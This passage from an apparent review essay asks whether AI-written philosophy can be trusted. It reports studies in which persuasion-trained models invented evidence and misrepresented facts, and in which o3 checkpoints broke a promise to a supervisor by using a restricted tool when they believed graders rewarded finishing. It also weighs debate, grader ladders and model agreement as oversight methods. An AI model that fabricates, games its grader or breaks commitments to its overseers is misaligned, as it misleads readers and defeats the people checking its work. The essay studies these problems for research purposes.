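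*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether it was making things up. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

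Training worked very well by that measure. The smaller of the two main models raised a stubborn juror's probability, which started at 0.1, by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 afterwards. But the number of invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror to change its mind.

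Logical arguments, like inventions, tended to go with larger rises in the juror's probability. The reward did not distinguish between the two, so the models could use whichever came more easily. Some of the inventions seem to have been honest mistakes, in the sense that the model did not recognise them as inventions when asked. Models from later in training were worse at recognising them. The juror was also a model, and human jurors might be harder to fool.

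Wei and colleagues reduced the problem by combining advice on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and penalties for dishonest ones. The penalties worked because the judge could compare each claim with the list of evidence. A judge could catch an invented quotation in a philosophy essay the same way, but could not settle a disputed premise by this kind of comparison.

### Learning what the grader wants

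A capable model might learn to work out what its grader will reward and provide that, which is a more general skill than exploiting a particular judge's weaknesses. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to write good essays and a model that aims to get high marks will behave the same way as long as the grader gives high marks to good essays.

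Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the models believed about their grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the opposite. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that they needed to finish the task.

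| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told graders reward finishing | Broke it when told graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate test, the documents described preferences about coding style. During training, the models became more likely to side with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, but their choices changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other. So the models were not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

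OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and none of the tests involved philosophy. But the same habit would cause trouble in a philosophy essay. A model that predicted its grader would side with Moore could defend Moore for that reason, however good the sceptic's argument was. The grader might rate its essays highly, and a reader who shared the grader's views would have no reason to suspect that the essays had been written to match them.

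### Does training on mathematics help with philosophy?

Developers could avoid rewards that depend on a judge if training on tasks with checkable answers also made models better at philosophy. Someone who learns to find a missing step in a proof might also become better at finding a hidden premise in an essay.

Cooper and colleagues found little sign of this. Developers train "reasoning" models to think at length before answering, and Cooper and colleagues understand that this training is mostly on mathematics and programming. The study made ten comparisons of how a model ranked critiques with and without this kind of thinking. Thinking made the rankings slightly better in six, slightly worse in three, and no different in one. The largest difference was 0.015, within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess is that what models learn from mathematics and programming doesn't generalise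 to conceptual questions.

That may be true, but the comparison doesn't test it very well. In six of the ten pairs, the same model had its thinking switched on or off. Both settings use whatever the model learned in training, so these pairs show only that thinking for longer did not help. The other four pairs compare separately trained models, and the reasoning version did slightly better in three of them.

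The full ranking is more hopeful. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had a loss of 0.094, while GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model dated two days earlier, had a loss of 0.127. GPT-5 and another version of o3 took the top two places. These models differ in many ways besides their training on checkable tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gap that training explains. Judging critiques is also only part of philosophy, and a model could do it well without being able to think of an original argument.

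A better experiment would train one of two copies of a model on mathematics, then have philosophers grade essays by both without knowing which copy wrote which. If the trained copy got higher grades, developers could improve a model's philosophy without rewarding it for pleasing a philosopher.

Even if reasoning skill carries over from mathematics to philosophy, bad habits may carry over with it. Wei and colleagues found that models trained to win convictions also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. And o3 became more attentive to its grader during training that was only meant to make it more capable. Training on mathematics could improve a model's reasoning, and the model could still use that ability in philosophy to work out which conclusion its reader wants.

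## Whether it matters that a machine wrote the argument

A reader who knows that models can learn to please their readers may want to know who wrote an essay before she spends an afternoon on it. She doesn't need to know who wrote a certified proof. If several checkers accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would believe the result just as firmly whoever had sent it in. A philosophical essay also gives its reasons on the page, so one might expect its author to matter just as little.

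### The case that only the argument counts

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that journals should judge a philosophy paper by its excellence, whoever or whatever wrote it. They imagine Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal with a cover letter explaining this, and the referees and editors accept the paper before they read the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish it. They would say the same if Bob had thrown his laptop down the stairs and it had produced the paper as it fell.

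The example works because it assumes that the paper is excellent, which an editor has yet to find out about a real submission. An editor who received thousands of papers generated by laptops falling down stairs would be sensible to read them last.

Other philosophers appeal to mathematics. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Matthew Braham asked in summer 2026 whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. He asked the same about a convincing answer to the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why brain processes come with any experience at all. Kris Rhodes replied that readers instead have to decide whether to read something because a computer *claims* to have solved the problem. Mathematicians, unlike philosophers, can check such a claim formally.

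A few months later an AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the outcome supports Rhodes. Mathematicians accepted the proof although hardly anyone has read it, so a machine's argument can be worth believing without being worth reading. An AI's answer to the hard problem could not succeed that way, because people would have to read it to decide whether to believe it.

Braham's comparison holds up better for some smaller questions. He points out that readers can check Kant's claim, which Braham thinks is false, that the different formulations of the basic moral law are equivalent. A single case in which two formulations give different verdicts would refute it, and once somebody has described such a case, it hardly matters who thought of it.

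### Authorship as evidence

In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, who had run the experiment with imitations of Dennett, argued that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. His case is about what readers are able to tell:

1. Readers have limited time, and outside their own specialism they cannot test every nuance of a text.
2. So they need evidence about which texts deserve study and how far to trust the details.
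3. Expert philosophers think better than language models, and their choice of words reflects sensitivities that they may not know they have.
4. So the fact that an expert wrote a text is evidence that it deserves study, and better evidence than if a model had written it.

Schwitzgebel says this would be true even if the two texts were identical. That sounds odd, but a small calculation explains it. Suppose that half of the papers experts write on some topic are good, compared with a tenth of those by models. A careful reader approves of 80% of the good papers she reads and 20% of the bad ones. If she approves of a paper, the probability that it is good is

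expert: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8
model: (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

If a proof checker that never accepts a bad proof replaces the reader, the 0.2 becomes 0 and both probabilities become 1. The author matters only because the reader can be fooled, so the author's identity adds less as the check improves. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If models learn to write bad papers that readers approve more often, the second probability falls further.

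Knowing who wrote an argument can also change how someone reads it. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument had asked Claude to continue a half-written paper and found some of its reasoning hard to follow. If a human had written the passage, the commenter would have assumed that it made sense and was worth the effort, but the commenter had no such confidence in Claude. Few people would finish a book as difficult as the *Critique of Pure Reason* without that kind of trust in its author.

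Schwitzgebel is also wary of a common compromise, in which a person has a model write a text and then approves it. He says it is easy to accept a word that is only roughly right, whereas someone writing from scratch has to look for the right one. He does not object to every use of language models in writing.

The third premise is the most open to doubt. Experts on Dennett picked out his answers only about half the time, even against the weak models of 2022, so an expert's special sensitivity may often not show in a paragraph. Schwitzgebel could reply that this is why readers need to be told who wrote it.

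### Whether publication is evidence enough

Dale Miller, another commenter, agrees that authorship is useful evidence about a random paper on the internet. But he thinks publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that the author then matters much less. In the example above, suppose that two referees as careful as the reader had each independently approved the paper before she did. An expert's paper would then have a probability of about 0.98 of being good, and a model's about 0.88. Publication therefore closes most of the gap, as Miller says.

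A commenter calling himself Grumpy Logician objected that papers vary a lot even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than any referee. He would rather read a paper by a philosopher he respects than a random one from the same journal. Miller said he would too, but was unsure how much he would prefer a paper by a human stranger to one by an AI. That is a good answer for journals, because their referees usually don't know who wrote a submission and so can't use the author's reputation.

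Miller's reply assumes that the referees were careful people. But some referees now use AI to write their reports, and referees also miss things. Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026) describes a retraction that followed an exposé in another journal, *Bioethics*. The journal's checks missed the fake references, even though whether a reference exists is one of the few questions about a philosophy paper that has a definite answer. A subtle mistake about closure of knowledge would be much harder to catch.

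### Telling who wrote a paper

Eli Alshanetsky shares Schwitzgebel's view of expert prose but thinks journals cannot require it, because they have no public method of verifying who wrote something. They would have to rely on pledges and editors' hunches. Authors would then need either a reputation for honesty or a knack for sounding human to a particular group of editors, and Alshanetsky fears this would end anonymous review. The Open Library of Humanities, a journal publisher, also says that judging authorship from the writing is no longer viable.

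Software seems to be better than people at detecting AI-written text. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, used a detector called MELD on papers from two journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and two large preprint archives. He set its false positive rate to 1% on papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. The 12% estimate covers AI assistance of any kind.

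MELD's developers report that it catches 99.7% of AI text at that setting. Suppose AI wrote 120 of a journal's 1,000 submissions. MELD would flag nearly all of those and about 9 of the other 880, so roughly one flagged paper in fourteen would be human-written. That is too many if an editor rejects papers because of a flag alone. Another detector, Pangram, has a reported false positive rate of one in 10,000 and would probably flag none of the 880. According to *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, large audits found its rates no worse for people writing in English as a second language.

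So Alshanetsky seems too pessimistic about catching text that comes straight from a model. But Noichl says it is still difficult to distinguish AI editing or translation from full generation, and a journal that cares who did the thinking needs to tell them apart. A detector also wouldn't help much if a philosopher took an argument from a model and wrote it up in her own words.

### If models overtake the experts

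Schwitzgebel's third premise is about current models, and it may not remain true. If models became better philosophers than people, his argument would give readers a reason to prefer a paper because a machine wrote it. He could accept this without giving up any part of the argument.

It would be hard to tell when a model deserved a good reputation in philosophy. Models earned their reputation in mathematics with proofs that others could check, but a philosopher's reputation depends largely on what other philosophers think of her work. A model could earn one the same way, but only if enough people first read what it writes.

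Readers would also still have to choose what to read if models were better. Kenny Easwaran, who also commented on Schwitzgebel's argument, spoke to someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading.

### More papers than anyone can check

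The philosopher Kevin Scharp, known for his work on the concept of truth, says in *The Verification Problem* that he used AI to produce about 2,000 papers and 22 books on mathematics, philosophy and several technical fields, faster than any institution could verify them. Later in the same statement, he gives the number of papers as 256. An expert has validated three of the results, all mathematical.

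Scharp says he can produce a new mathematical argument in an afternoon but needs at least a week to check it properly. At a week each, one person would need about five years to check 256 papers and about forty to check 2,000. He admits that he cannot verify them all himself and proposes making checking a communal job, with each paper labelled by how much scrutiny it has had.

The labels are a good idea, but the proposal needs a great many volunteers, and anyone who spends a week on one of Scharp's papers has less time for other people's. Patrick Lin, also commenting on Schwitzgebel's argument, prefers to save time by ignoring anything written with AI. He worries about people who use AI to produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. His rule will exclude some good work, as will any rule for choosing what to read.

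If the thousand papers from OpenAI came with formal proofs, a checker could pick out the several dozen correct ones, and mathematicians would only have to look among those for the ten worth reading. Philosophers have no such checker, so they would have to search all thousand.

Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated submissions have already flooded some philosophy journals. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, calls many such papers dubious, but he expects AI systems to eventually drive a significant part of philosophical research and welcomes this.

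### What the journals decided

Three leading journals have adopted AI policies for different reasons. Daily Nous reported on the policies at *Ethics*, in *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, and at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, after the experiment with Goldstein's article. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* is the source for its own policy (BJPS 2026).

| Journal and date | Rule | Main reason |
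|---|---|---|
| *Ethics*, December 2025 | No AI authors; authors must disclose AI content, which may count against a paper | AI cannot take responsibility, and authors must not take credit for work that isn't theirs |
| *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, August 2026 | No AI-authored content | Journals identify talented researchers |
| *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, October 2026 | No AI authors; authors must declare all use, and using AI for arguments or prose risks rejection | Philosophy is "by persons, for persons" and aims at understanding |

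The argument from responsibility is the most widely accepted. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) describes a near-unanimous rule that AI cannot be an author because it is not accountable. This rules out very little, since a person can take responsibility for a machine's text by signing it, as Goldstein did. Douglas Portmore, the editor of *Ethics*, also says authors may use a chatbot to help polish their own sentences.

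The argument from talent goes further, because it would exclude even an excellent paper if a machine wrote it. Eva and colleagues reply that people would still want philosophy journals in a utopia where nobody needed a job. That is probably true, but it doesn't contradict *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, which argues that philosophers today have many other ways to share ideas but few other ways to show their talent for producing them.

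Understanding is a less obvious reason to exclude machines. A commenter on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) argues that a philosophy paper, like a proof, is valuable for the understanding it gives its readers, whoever wrote it. If so, a journal that wants its readers to understand more should publish whatever helps them understand. In the third policy, the words "by persons" exclude machines, and they express a view about what philosophy is.

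All three policies depend heavily on honesty. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* even forbids referees and editors to run submissions through Pangram, to protect confidentiality. Another commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument cites a study in which only 76 of 75,000 academic papers disclosed using AI.

Eva and colleagues propose that journals accept AI-written papers if at least one person sponsors each paper. The sponsor would check the paper and its references and vouch for its quality. To keep the numbers down, a journal might review only a fixed number of such papers a year, require three sponsors for each, or let each philosopher sponsor one a year. Even if Scharp has 2,000 papers, the last rule would let him sponsor only one of them a year.

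The limit is the best part of the proposal. A philosopher with one chance a year would choose carefully, so her choice would give readers some of the evidence that Schwitzgebel wants from authorship. But his worry about nodding along applies to sponsors too. And someone willing to lie could avoid the limit by submitting the papers as her own.

### Taking a conclusion on trust

People who cannot follow an argument often believe its conclusion because a trusted source asserts it. Patients believe their doctors, and nearly everyone who believes the Riemann hypothesis relies on reports about the checkers. Yet many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring in this way about morality, or about philosophy in general.

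One reason is that deference leaves a person without understanding. The philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who starts to wonder whether it is wrong to eat meat. She asks a reliable friend instead of thinking it through, and believes him when he says it is. Even if he is right, Eleanor cannot explain why or answer somebody who disagrees, and she may not know whether eating eggs is wrong too. A commenter on Kaufman's post adds that a person who works out for himself why rape is wrong may also come to see women in vulnerable situations differently. He doubts that an answer from an AI could produce that change.

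Another reason is that it is hard to know whom to trust. Sarah McGrath, who also works on moral deference, points out that people have no independent way to check a supposed moral expert's record, whereas anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather. People could count how often an ethicist agrees with them, but that would favor ethicists who share their mistakes.

David Enoch defends moral deference by considering people who have to act. He imagines supporting his country's wars when they begin and later coming to think he was wrong, while a friend judges them correctly from the start. When the next war begins, he should defer to his friend, because insisting on his own judgement would put other people at greater risk for the sake of his own understanding. The example also suggests that one can find someone trustworthy, without already knowing the right answers, by noticing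 whose judgements one later comes to share.

Enoch seems right about such cases. Deferring also need not leave Eleanor permanently without understanding, since she can stop eating meat today and ask her friend for his reasons tomorrow.

A machine might reach a moral conclusion for reasons that nobody can follow. Martin Peterson raised a mild version of this problem when *Ethics* announced its policy. He imagined an AI that checks the validity of an argument too complex for any human to grasp. If a proof assistant certifies the steps and readers can judge the premises for themselves, accepting the argument requires little deference. But small doubts about each of hundreds of premises can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

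It is much worse if the machine says that a practice is wrong without giving an argument. Eleanor's friend can explain his judgement, but nobody can explain the machine's, so everybody lacks understanding, not only the person who defers. Enoch's way of finding a trustworthy adviser also becomes less reliable, because people who talk to the machine every day may come to share its judgements because it has persuaded them. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* adds that people want a speaker to stake her reputation on what she says and to answer questions about it.

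Enoch's defence still gives some reason for caution. If a machine with a good record warned that a farming method caused terrible suffering, and another method cost little more, a farmer might do well to switch without knowing why. The same reasoning would not justify harming someone on the machine's word, because deferring would then put other people at risk. It also offers very little to a reader asking whether she can know that she has hands, because nobody is in danger while she decides, and she wants an explanation more than a verdict.

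### Whether philosophy aims at truths

Goldstein defended his use of Claude by saying that his goal was to discover "new, important truths" (quoted in Linacre 2026, *Philosophically speaking*). Kaufman was criticizing this way of thinking when he complained that philosophy will never produce a pile of truths. Defenders of AI often ask whether anyone would care who had found a cure for cancer, as long as it worked. Kaufman thinks philosophy is much more like literature, because a philosopher's work expresses a particular outlook and voice, so where the ideas came from is crucial. He also thinks that talking to other philosophers is an essential part of the work, which someone alone with a chatbot misses.

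David Wallace replied by asking whether the value of philosophy lies in what philosophers produce or in the process of producing it. His example is *Elbow Room*, Dennett's book on free will. Most of its readers never met Dennett. If the book is valuable because of its effect on them, an AI that could write books that good could do philosophy. Wallace thinks AI can't write such books yet, and probably won't any time soon. If the value lies in how Dennett came to write the book, AI cannot do philosophy however good its books are.

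Whether it matters that a machine wrote an argument may depend on whether you are its author or its reader. Another commenter, Mitchell-Yellin, distinguishes a work's value to its author from its value to its readers. An author may refuse to use AI because she wants to work the problem out herself, while her readers don't mind how she did it, and neither is making a mistake. This seems right, and it weakens Kaufman's objection, which gives philosophers a good reason to do their own thinking but doesn't give readers a reason to ignore a good argument from a machine.

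An unnamed commenter argues to Kaufman that even if philosophers never agree on which moral theory is true, they can still discover smaller truths, such as that a theory has a surprising consequence or that two views are incompatible. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why philosophy is worth doing, except as a game like chess. But if such truths exist, a fast and capable AI should help to find them. Jimenez-Cordero adds that much of this work is the largely mechanical task of trying objections against one version of a theory after another, and expects AI to excel at it.

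The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, since novels are neither games nor collections of truths, and people have good reasons to read them. In a later comment, Kaufman says he never denied that philosophy makes progress, only that it makes the kind many philosophers imagine. He also points out that the subject includes Augustine, Montaigne and Nietzsche.

His comparison with literature is convincing for those writers. Someone who opens Montaigne's essays wants to know what Montaigne thought, and a machine's imitation couldn't tell her that. But plenty of people discuss Gettier's cases without having read his paper. They want to know whether the man in the example has knowledge, and they could ask the same question if a machine had invented him.

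## Proposed substitutes for a proof checker

A reader can think through for herself whether Gettier's character has knowledge. Many people also hope to use AI on questions that are harder to judge, such as which moral theory is true. Several writers have proposed ways to make a model's answers trustworthy when no proof checker can verify them. Bentham's Bulldog discusses some of these proposals and thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

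### A record on questions with known answers

The researcher Carl Shulman outlined one proposal in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, and Bentham's Bulldog filled in the details two years later. Developers would start with several AIs that follow different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to judgements about particular cases than to general principles, while another might do the reverse or give more weight to simplicity. The developers would test each AI on questions with checkable answers, in subjects like mathematics, physics and forecasting. They would then put philosophical questions to the AI with the best record.

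Shulman adds that the rules should be few and simple, because a long enough list could contain the answers. He also says developers should train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and keep only rules that make this very hard. Finally, they could give an AI only data from 1900 and ask it to forecast quantum mechanics. Success would show that its rules work on hard questions with little direct evidence, which are closer to philosophical questions than questions about next month's inflation rate are.

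Few historical cases can serve as tests of this kind. Shulman points out that if developers adjust an AI after grading its answers about quantum mechanics, they also give it a hint about nuclear weapons, so a question about nuclear weapons is no longer a fair test.

A bigger problem is that AIs with the same record can start from different intuitions. Suppose four AIs each answer 100 factual questions. Two reason carefully and get 90 right, and two reason carelessly and get 70 right. In each pair, one AI starts from the intuition that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, and the other from the intuition that one should always save the greater number.

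| | Wrong to push | Save the greater number |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 right | 90 right |
| Careless | 70 right | 70 right |

If a careful AI has a 90% chance of getting each question right and a careless one has a 70% chance, a score of 90 is

(0.9/0.7)⁹⁰ × (0.1/0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 113,000

times as likely to come from a careful AI. The record is therefore superb evidence about who reasons carefully. But the two careful AIs have the same record, so someone who thought their intuitions equally likely to be right before the test should still think so afterwards. Asking another million factual questions would not help. Nor would checkable questions about ethics, because both AIs could correctly predict that 56% of philosophers say one ought not to push the man. Predicting what philosophers think doesn't require agreeing with them.

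Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an AI may need the right intuitions to reach the right moral view, but argues that a highly capable AI might not have the known biases that often lead human intuitions astray, such as failing to grasp how much worse a large disaster is than a small one. This is a good reply when a bias explains the intuition. It is less helpful in the footbridge case, because people who think it wrong to push the man know that five is more than one.

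The record might still favour one general method over another. If AIs that trust cases over principles did better in science, that would be some reason to trust cases in ethics too, and so to trust the judgement against pushing. The strength of that reason depends on how much ethics resembles science, which the test doesn't settle. In the comments on the essay at Forethought, the research organisation that published it, a reader says that people should also ask whether an AI's rules seem plausible in their own right. A reply suggests adding philosophical questions that people are already confident they can answer. These would expose an AI that found pointless torture acceptable, but if the questions were disputed, examiners would only be rewarding AIs for agreeing with them.

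Shulman's plan would be most useful for moral disputes that depend on facts. He recalls that people who wanted to bar women from certain professions used to argue that women did not want to enter them, but if that were true, it is hard to see why anyone needed a ban. An AI with an excellent factual record could quickly expose false premises like this, and moral conclusions that depended on them would lose their support.

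### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes starting with human philosophers, who would grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the conclusions the philosophers prefer. Developers would use the grades to train an AI that is slightly better at philosophy than its graders. That AI would then grade the next one, and so on. If every grader can recognise work a little better than its own, the final AI could be far better at philosophy than any person, and people would have a reason to trust it.

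The plan therefore works only if good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Parfit, since far more people can see that his work is very good than could have written it. But philosophers who admire Parfit still disagree about whether he was right. A commenter on the essay doubts that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it.

The cryptographer Wei Dai has similar doubts. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Wei Dai, 2024) compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image models did badly at the time. He expected developers to fix the hands eventually, because anyone can spot a hand with six fingers and it is easy to photograph more hands. Image models did later get much better at hands. But people can't easily tell how good a model is at philosophy, or quickly produce more good examples. A commenter replied that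 people would notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and would not rely on them, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Wei Dai answered that developers may optimise AIs for persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive arguments. The models that learned to win convictions by inventing evidence make this worry more credible.

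Even if graders can recognise better work than their own, a small bias can build up from one rung to the next. Suppose that the graders slightly overrate essays that side with Moore against the sceptic. The first AI sides with Moore in half of its essays, and each round of training multiplies the odds that it does so by 1.2. After n rounds the odds are 1.2ⁿ to 1, which gives these shares:

| Rounds of training | Essays siding with Moore |
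|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 97% |

No single round changes the share by more than five percentage points, so the shift would be easy to miss. Biases in random directions would do less harm. If each round were equally likely to favour Moore or the sceptic, the share after twenty rounds would be between 33% and 67% about three times in four. But each generation of graders learns its standards from the one before, so it will probably inherit the same bias.

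Philosophers could watch for a drift like this and stop the training when they saw one. However, if Moore is right and better philosophers are more likely to see that he is, successful training would also produce a steady rise to 97%. A mathematician in the same position could run some of the AI's proofs through a proof checker's kernel to find out whether the training was succeeding.

Making the steps smaller would only partly help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work by Engels and colleagues on how well AIs oversee stronger AIs in four kinds of game. The overseers succeeded less often as the AIs they oversaw got stronger, which is a reason to keep each grader close in ability to the AI it grades. But smaller steps mean more rounds of grading in which a shared bias can grow.

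Bentham's Bulldog raises the further possibility that an ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian. Graders who reward only good reasoning would then have no reason to prefer either, and different ladders could lead to different moral theories. The essay replies that enough competence in biology lets people see that the theory of evolution is true, and enough competence in philosophy might let them see that a moral theory is true. But biologists also had fossils as evidence, and it is not clear what would play that role in ethics.

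### Agreement between models

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs separately and trusting them on the subjects where they converge. Their agreement might be a reason to believe an answer, but it is a weaker reason if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers seem equally likely beforehand, and each model is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all five answer yes, the odds that yes is correct are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%.

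Now suppose that the models learned from much the same texts, so that 90% of the time they all repeat whatever answer those texts suggest, which is right 70% of the time. Only in the other 10% of cases do they make up their minds independently. The probability that all five agree on the right answer is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.647,

and the probability that all five agree on the wrong one is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.270.

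When the five agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.647/(0.647 + 0.270), or about 70.5%. A single model would be right 70% of the time, so asking four more has added half a percentage point. A standard formula from statistics gives a similar result. If the errors of n models have a correlation of r, averaging their answers is as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. For five models and a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.09. Even a million such models would count for only about 1.11.

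Nobody knows the true correlation for philosophy, and 0.9 may be too high. But models' errors seem far from independent. Models from different companies learn from many of the same books and websites, developers train them to please similar graders, and the simulated physicists and philosophers of science varied less in their views than real ones did.

The composition of a panel of models can affect whether discussion makes it more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked panels to decide which of two claims about a scientific or technical topic was true, after instructing some members to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the question, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. Accuracy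 rose from 58% to 64% when the seven members were drawn from five different models and given different personas.

In the panels of copies, minority members gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Going from three members to seven did not significantly improve accuracy in any version of the experiment.

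When copies of a model agree after a discussion, they may just have adopted the majority answer. Panels of different models are better, at least for questions of fact. They may do less well on philosophical questions, because even models that have learned different facts have been trained on much the same arguments about topics such as free will.

Developers could make the models more independent by leaving some texts out of their training data. If a model trained on no philosophy written after 1962 came up with a case like Gettier's by itself, that would be better evidence that the case reveals something about knowledge than agreement among five models that were all trained on discussions of Gettier.

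Disagreement among models is easier to interpret than agreement. If five similar models give five mutually incompatible answers, at least four of them are wrong, and a reader has good reason not to trust any of them yet.

A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Wei Dai, 2019) proposes a weaker kind of agreement. People would keep building better models of philosophical reasoning until the models' answers continued to agree with each other, and with those of careful human reasoners, as the models improved. The answers would not need to be identical, as long as each model rated the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous. This would be easier to achieve, and it might be enough for someone who has to act. Wei Dai replied that all the models might fail on a whole class of problems that nobody had thought of and so nobody would have tested. This is the case in the calculation above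 where all five repeat the same mistake.

### Debate before a judge

Another proposal, made by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, is to have two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Developers would reward the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so the AIs would learn to win by arguing for the truth. A judge would have reason to trust the method if the debater with the right answer usually won in tests.

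In a debate about the brain in a vat, one AI might argue that nobody can know that they are not in the vat, and the other might point out that its opponent has used "know" in two senses. The judge could check this by rereading the argument, so the debate would have helped. But two good debaters would soon stop making such mistakes. The judge would then have to decide whether perception can justify a belief without independent support, and she might have only her own intuition to go on. Wei Dai's 2019 essay draws a related contrast with mathematics, where a proof can end any dispute. He suggests that in philosophy there may be no fixed number of debate rounds that settles every question.

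The most recent large experiment, by Carro and colleagues, involved 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules), in three short speeches each. The judges chose between a true claim and a false one before reading the debate and again afterwards. For comparison, other people questioned a single AI that argued for one of the claims, whether or not that claim was true. The table also shows results for two AI judges that had not been told what to believe.

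| Judge | What the judge read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People judging alone | One AI arguing for one claim | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The rise for people judging alone is encouraging but easy to overrate. These judges started at 41% accuracy, partly because the researchers had chosen about half of them for their false beliefs about the topic. If the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%. People's confidence was informative, however, as judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but overall the results give little support to the idea that weaker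 models can replace human judges.

Elasky and colleagues tested a version in which one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and a second model, the critic, says whether it is correct. A weaker model then judges the solution. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong ones. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement brought no measurable improvement.

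A critic of a philosophical essay can sometimes give the judge something to check, such as a misquotation or a step that doesn't follow. The results should carry over fairly well to those objections. A judge can also consider a counterexample like Gettier's, but she can't run it the way a programmer runs a test case. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their findings extend to subjects without such checks.

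Both experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could count how often the judges were right. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro and colleagues (2025) recorded models' opinions on subjective questions, which have no known answers, and then had the models debate them. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, but when their arguments were compared, those *against* their beliefs were rated better. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described character, even though the researchers had designed that character to conflict with the models' own views.

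This is useful evidence about persuasion, but it can't show whether debate leads judges towards the truth on such questions. It does suggest that debaters, like the versions of o3 that adapted to their graders, may pay close attention to what the judge favours. Training may strengthen this habit. The 2026 paper by Carro and colleagues cites a study from the same year in which training models to debate before a weaker judge improved their accuracy on mathematical problems, but also taught them to exploit the judge. In another study from that year, models trained by debate gamed their rewards less than models trained by a standard method using AI feedback.

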